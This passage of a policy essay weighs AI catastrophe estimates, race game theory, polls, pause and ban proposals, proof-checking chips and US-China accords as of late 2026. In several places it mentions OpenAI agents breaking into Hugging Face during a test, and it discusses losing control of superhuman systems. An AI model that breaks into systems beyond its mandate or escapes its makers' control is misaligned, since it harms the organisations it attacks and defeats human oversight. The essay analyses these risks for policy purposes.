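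Jones's simple model leaves out any chance to make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in an extension of Jones's *AI Dilemma*, added growth without AI and progress in safety during a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had affected the results on how long to pause, and fixing it made pausing worthwhile in some cases where it had not been in the original results. Such models are easy to get wrong even when everyone accepts the assumptions. Jones also cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when some of the damage would be irreversible.

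In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even more risk. Making AI somewhat safer may tempt them to launch sooner, so sharing safety techniques won't always reduce the overall danger.

### Estimates of catastrophe

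All these models need a probability of catastrophe, and published estimates range from less than 1% to near certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave 3%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose title Bostrom was answering, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like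 today's.

Averaging these numbers would be misleading because they don't describe the same event. Some are about extinction, while others include outcomes where people survive but lose control of their future. A forecast for 2100 also allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superhuman system by then. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds one, and a 6% chance of extinction if they do, will forecast 3%, but the relevant figure for deciding whether to build it is 6%.

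Researchers' estimates can depend on how the question is worded. When Grace's team asked a different group of researchers about catastrophe caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median estimate was higher, at 10%, even though this kind of catastrophe can't be more likely than AI catastrophe in general.

Even the method of averaging makes a large difference. If near certainty counts as 95%, the ordinary average of 0.38%, 10% and 95% is 35%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 7%. If we use Bostrom's formula with the death rate he assumes, and safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, waiting is better at 35% and launching immediately is better at 7% or 10%. The estimates also aren't independent, because the people who make them read one another's work. Those who worry most about AI are probably more likely to study its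 dangers. No one has a record of successful predictions about human extinction. Most of these figures are several years old, so they predate recent systems and the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The estimates therefore can't show whether building AI more capable than people would be safe or disastrous, only that informed people disagree about the risk by a factor of more than a hundred. Anyone who proposes to build it should say how much risk they would accept and what evidence shows that the real risk is lower. Russell's demand for proof puts that burden on the developer, which is reasonable when the developer chooses to create the danger.

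### What the sums leave out

There are options between building now and never building, as Bostrom recognises when he considers delay and testing. Governments can also pay for more safety research, an option Jones examines in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). If a year of well-funded research would reduce the risk more than a year of ordinary research, comparing only "build" with "wait" misses the best policy.

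The simple models also treat every failure as immediate death. People might instead survive but lose control of their future, perhaps slowly. Suppose someone with 40 years left would have 60 if AI went well, and there is a 10% chance of extinction. Building looks clearly better, with an average of 54 years. Now add a 30% chance that people survive but lose control, and live so badly that the rest of their lives is worth only ten good years. The average falls to 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 39, slightly worse than not building. Treating every failure as death can also make building look worse than it is, since a system with the wrong aims might not kill everyone. Bostrom mentions this as a reason people might tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned AI.

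He adds in a footnote that his probability of doom can be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. Both would be terrible, but in the second case the survivors could raise children and avoid repeating the mistake.

Some of the gains don't require superhuman systems. Tools that help with one disease at a time would raise the 40 years that people have without superintelligence. If they raised that to 50 years, and a superhuman system would give people 60, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 33% to 17%. If a superhuman system would give people 1,400 years, the ten extra years would hardly change the acceptable risk, and narrower tools would have to slow ageing itself to make much difference. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five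 years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Human-level assistants might also achieve part of Russell's tenfold richer world, which depends on using existing knowledge better.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. Bostrom told his critics that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that his analysis could inform a choice about AI no matter who makes it. But a heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only her own life, while whoever launches a superhuman system risks everyone's. Even if the average person would gain years of life, someone who is young and healthy or doesn't want to gamble might be worse off.

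## Who may decide, and whether a decision not to build could hold

Unlike a heart patient offered an operation, people outside a few companies have no way to refuse a superhuman system. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that governments were completely failing in their duty by letting private companies play Russian roulette with every person on Earth, Lrytas reported.

Requiring that whoever decides must answer to the people at risk is more reasonable than requiring everyone's consent. If everyone had to consent, one person could block every new power station, and a stranger could veto AI that a dying patient wanted built. Company directors answer mainly to shareholders. A national legislature is better, but even the US Congress would be deciding for the whole world while representing only about 4% of its people.

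### What Americans say when asked

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the most detailed poll on superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Respondents read a description of systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. 30% said nobody should ever develop such systems, and 34% said developers should first confirm that they can make them safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) Another 16% were content with development through normal business or as quickly as possible.

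The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 64% oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions. That is fair, but slightly more than half of that 64% would accept it if developers met a condition much like Russell's. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose the fastest option, so it includes people who gave no clear answer or would leave the matter to ordinary business.

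The description may also have influenced the answers by telling people that many researchers believe expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which is a disputed forecast. People who agree with one policy may also agree with its opposite. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

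Older polls show how much the wording matters. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a poll in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. When the question gave more detail, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up. The AIMS survey itself let people answer that the pace was fine or that they were uncertain, and 30% and 19% did so, respectively. Only 2.5% thought development was too slow, so about half thought it was too fast.

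More recent polls have been about AI in general. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

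CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The 30% who reject superhuman AI could hold both views. "AI" in that poll includes translation programs and medical research, which they needn't oppose, and a person can want slower development everywhere and still want their own country to stay ahead.

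These polls are good evidence that American companies don't have the public's agreement to build superhuman systems under present conditions. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular law, and they don't measure the views of the 96% of humanity outside the United States. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people's first choices for who should decide whether and how to develop such systems were international scientific organisations and national regulators, while technology companies came fourth.

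### Why companies and countries keep building

Russell thinks the head of every major AI company would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because investors would fire him. According to Lrytas, Russell said some had admitted this publicly and others privately. Countries can face the same problem.

Two countries each choose whether to build a superhuman system. The one that wins gains 6, and the one left behind loses 10. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the average result is −2. Building also risks a catastrophe that would hurt both countries. On average, this risk costs each of them 2 if one country builds and 4 if both do. Each country's expected result is then:

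| | The other country stops | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 0 | −12 |
| This country builds | 4 | −6 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and each gets −6, though each would have got 0 if both had stopped. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the six neighbours with loyal assistants faced.

Inspections can help the two countries keep an agreement to stop, even if they sometimes miss a secret project or find it too late. Suppose one country cheats, and the other has a probability *d* of finding out early enough to start building and catch up. The cheating country's expected payoff is 4 × (1 − *d*) − 6 × *d*, or 4 − 10*d*, which is less than 0 when *d* is above 40%.

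Penalties also change the choice, as does a belief that catastrophe is more likely or more terrible, which means that the winner loses too:

| What changes | Result of building alone | Result if both build | Result of stopping alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −6 | −12 | Build |
| A penalty of 5 for building | −1 | −11 | −12 | Stop only if the other will |
| A penalty of 7 for building | −3 | −13 | −12 | Stop |
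| The risk costs 7 per builder, not 2 | −1 | −16 | −17 | Stop only if the other will |
| The risk costs 9 per builder, not 2 | −3 | −20 | −19 | Stop |

When each country is better off stopping only if the other stops too, neither wants to cheat on an agreement it trusts, but either will build if it expects the other to. Diplomacy can do the most good in these cases. In the original example, promises alone are useless because each country would gain by breaking them.

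*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reached similar results with a more elaborate model, in which racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. When the model allows one country to be ahead, the leader may be frightened enough to pause while the other country races on because it sees a small chance to overtake. A pause is easier to keep when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when nobody is sure that anyone can build such a system.

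Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Its 15% is a judgement drawn from surveys whose results vary widely, and the model leaves out people who would die during a pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They expect that room to grow as fear of losing control spreads, because governments act on the danger they perceive. By the same reasoning, a president who thinks the risk is a hoax will see no reason to stop.

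Scholars also disagree about how much a country would gain by winning the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent opponent. Other scholars expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. If a country gained only 1 by winning and lost only 1 by being left behind, each country in the invented example would do better to stop, whatever the other did.

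Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose a race with China, start a war by racing, or win and lose control of the AI it builds. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials who call for a race could create the rival they fear. But AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is and find it harder to detect a secret project early.

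Companies differ from countries because a government can make rules for all the companies in its territory. If an executive would stop once competitors had to stop too, that is a good reason to pass a law but does little to excuse building. The claim that executives can't stop alone needs some qualification, since OpenAI paused part of its own training after the Hugging Face break-in and its investors did not remove its chief executive, though a pause of several years would cost them far more.

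### The argument about China

In his 2024 talk, *AI*, Russell summarised an argument he hears "over and over again" from the industry. Companies argue that they can't make confident statements about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring such statements would stop them, and China would take over the world. Russell answered that the companies had caused this problem themselves by choosing a technology about which nobody can make such statements.

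That is a good answer to companies that complain about the burden of regulation, but not to an official who fears that China will use the same technology without the same rules. Russell addressed that fear in September 2026, telling NDTV that any country that loses control of an AI system endangers every other country, so China has its own reasons to agree to minimum standards. He cited the ban on CFCs, refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent. Countries with little else in common accepted the ban, and the ozone layer has largely recovered.

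The Montreal Protocol supports the claim that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, but protecting the ozone layer was easier than restricting superhuman AI would be. Scientists could measure the damage, manufacturers could switch to other gases, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Nobody has a substitute for superhuman AI that offers the same power, and many officials doubt that the danger is real.

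In 2023 Russell told the World Economic Forum that some people interpreted new Chinese rules as a ban on language models, because the rules required truthful output and the models can't guarantee it. Chinese companies kept releasing models, so that interpretation was wrong. More recently, some have withheld weights or reduced their models' ability to attack computers. This shows that they will accept limits on particular dangers, but not that they would give up the most capable systems.

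### Pauses, bans and a barrier

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the first large appeal, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Russell, Bengio and Musk. Russell told the World Economic Forum that the letter was meant to let slow-moving governments write rules before companies built and released anything more powerful, and that people had misunderstood it as a ban on research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023) summarises his defence of the letter in The Guardian, where he argued that governments must step in if technology companies refuse to see the risks.

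Russell was encouraged at first because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed that AI needed strict safety criteria and had said that the company would not be training GPT-5. But there was no general pause. OpenAI eventually released GPT-5, and Musk launched his own AI company within months of signing the letter. A voluntary six-month pause gives a company little protection from competitors who ignore it.

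In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. The statement would allow human-level assistants, at least if they aren't superintelligent when many copies work together. It doesn't specify how to measure the consensus or whose public support is required.

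The next appeals came from inside the industry, including an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Russell, apparently referring to it, told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of an enormous risk to humanity. He rejected the cynical explanation that they want to raise the value of their shares, and pointed out that Altman had talked about extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

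Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Russell welcomed Amodei's essay but thinks slowing down is the wrong aim. He told NDTV that slowing down was like heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants "non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing a system, and he thinks Amodei recognises the need for them in the essay.

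| Proposal | What it requires | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause, with time to write rules | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 during the pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Developing superintelligence until then |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, an agreed pace and global cooperation | Going faster than the agreed pace |
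| Russell's barrier | Evidence from the developer that the system is safe | Releasing a system without that evidence |

Russell's proposal has one advantage over a fixed pause, which is that a developer can't satisfy it by waiting. It also gives companies a reason to spend money on safety, since they can't sell the product until they have evidence that it's safe. But his comparison with the cliff makes slowing down sound less useful than it is. If nobody yet knows how to prove that a superhuman system is safe, more time helps researchers find out, which is roughly why Russell signed the 2023 letter.

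A barrier to release might also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released anything. Russell seems to see this, because he also told NDTV that the world needs "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody can build an uncontrollable system, let alone deploy it. Requiring such guarantees would put the barrier before training, when the developer has much less evidence to show. Until someone found a way to produce that evidence, the rule would work as a ban.

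### The case against restraint

Trump gave his reasons to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said that the United States leads the world in what he calls "super intelligence" and that he didn't want to destroy the technology's huge potential for prosperity. He rejected any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. But he also said the technology had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. This is milder than the view Russell attributes to him, that the whole story of AI risk is a hoax.

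Besides making his case for wide distribution, Zuckerberg supports "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in his August 2026 essay (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In September, ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry doesn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can act responsibly without a law, but not that every company will, or that a company's own judgement is good enough when the risk falls on everybody.

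The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected to the 2025 Statement on strategic grounds. In a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote, it warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

This is a strong argument against an American ban that no other country joins. It is much weaker against an agreement that both countries can check, or against safety rules that cost American companies only part of their lead. Everyone who makes the argument also assumes that the winner would control what it built, but a country would gain nothing by being the first to build a system that escaped its makers.

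### Chips that ask for a proof

An agreement also has to deal with people who never signed it. Computers today will run almost any program they are given, so Russell's answer is the proof-checking chips he proposed in his 2024 talk.

The method, proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s. A developer attaches a mathematical proof to a program, showing that it obeys a stated rule. Finding the proof may take a lot of work, but checking it is mechanical, so the chip can do it without anyone having to trust the developer or consult an official. Russell would also stop approved software from running on chips that don't check proofs. As more software needed the new chips, the old ones would become less useful and people would replace them.

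A proof might show that an ordinary program never touches memory that belongs to other programs. Russell's red lines for AI are much harder to state mathematically. One of them is helping terrorists make biological weapons, but the same explanation of how viruses spread could help a terrorist or a nurse, depending on who reads it.

AI models raise another difficulty, because the program that runs a model is short and does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is a maths tutor or a hacker, and the difference is in the weights. A chip that checked only the program would let both run. The proof would therefore have to cover the weights too, and nobody can yet prove such things about a network with a trillion weights. Applied strictly, Russell's rule would stop today's assistants from running, along with any superhuman system. Russell might accept this, since he thinks the industry chose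 the wrong technology, but hundreds of millions of users probably wouldn't.

The chips also face political obstacles. Somebody would have to write the rules they enforce, though Russell is right that no authority would need to certify each program. A government that wrote the rules could later ban software it disliked, such as private messaging. Neither China nor the United States is likely to rely on chips whose rules the other wrote. American limits on chip exports also give China a reason to develop its own supply, which would make a common standard harder to enforce.

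A narrower rule would have a better chance of holding. It could apply only to the specialised chips in the largest data centres. Few companies make these chips, and data centres of that size use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The chips could report very large training runs to inspectors without having to prove anything about the finished model. Phones and home computers would be exempt, and existing assistants could keep running. The rule wouldn't stop people from misusing models they had already downloaded. It would also become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computing power developers need.

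### The gene-edited twins

Biologists have had a limit of this kind for about a decade. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington on human gene editing concluded that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions.

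In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His experiment did not start a race between clinics or countries.

The limit on gene-edited babies is encouraging in one respect, because gene-editing equipment is fairly cheap and thousands of laboratories have it, whereas only a few organisations can afford to train the most advanced AI. A limit can also survive being broken if others treat the violation as a crime rather than a lead they have to match. But there was little to gain from breaking this one. Most parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and no government expected edited babies to give it power over its rivals. Russell made a similar point about human cloning, saying that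 AI would be harder to stop because it is worth so much more.

The authorities also failed to stop He before the twins were born. Punishing him afterward was enough to discourage imitators, but punishing someone after they had built a superhuman system would be much less useful, because the first violation might be irreversible.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The American government has chosen voluntary commitments. At the end of September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

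Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

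Auditors could give each company some assurance that the others aren't cutting corners, which would make restraint easier. But each company hires its own auditor, and a company that breaks a voluntary accord faces no legal penalty. The published commitments also don't prevent anyone from building a more capable system. To resemble Russell's barrier, they would have to include a test that a system could fail and consequences for companies that go ahead anyway.

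In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

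Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. This promise bears directly on a danger Rendall and colleagues describe, that governments in a race will hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. But it would be hard to check, because an outsider can't easily see how much of a decision an officer left to software.

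The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough and came days after Washington moved to tighten its chip restrictions. China threatened to retaliate. On the day he met Xi, Trump spoke against global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

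A channel for reporting incidents could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and officials who exchange testing methods may come to agree about how large the danger is. Both would help if each country were already willing to stop if the other did. But each government would choose what to report through the channel. For a ban to hold, each country would need a way to find projects that the other was hiding, and neither had publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.
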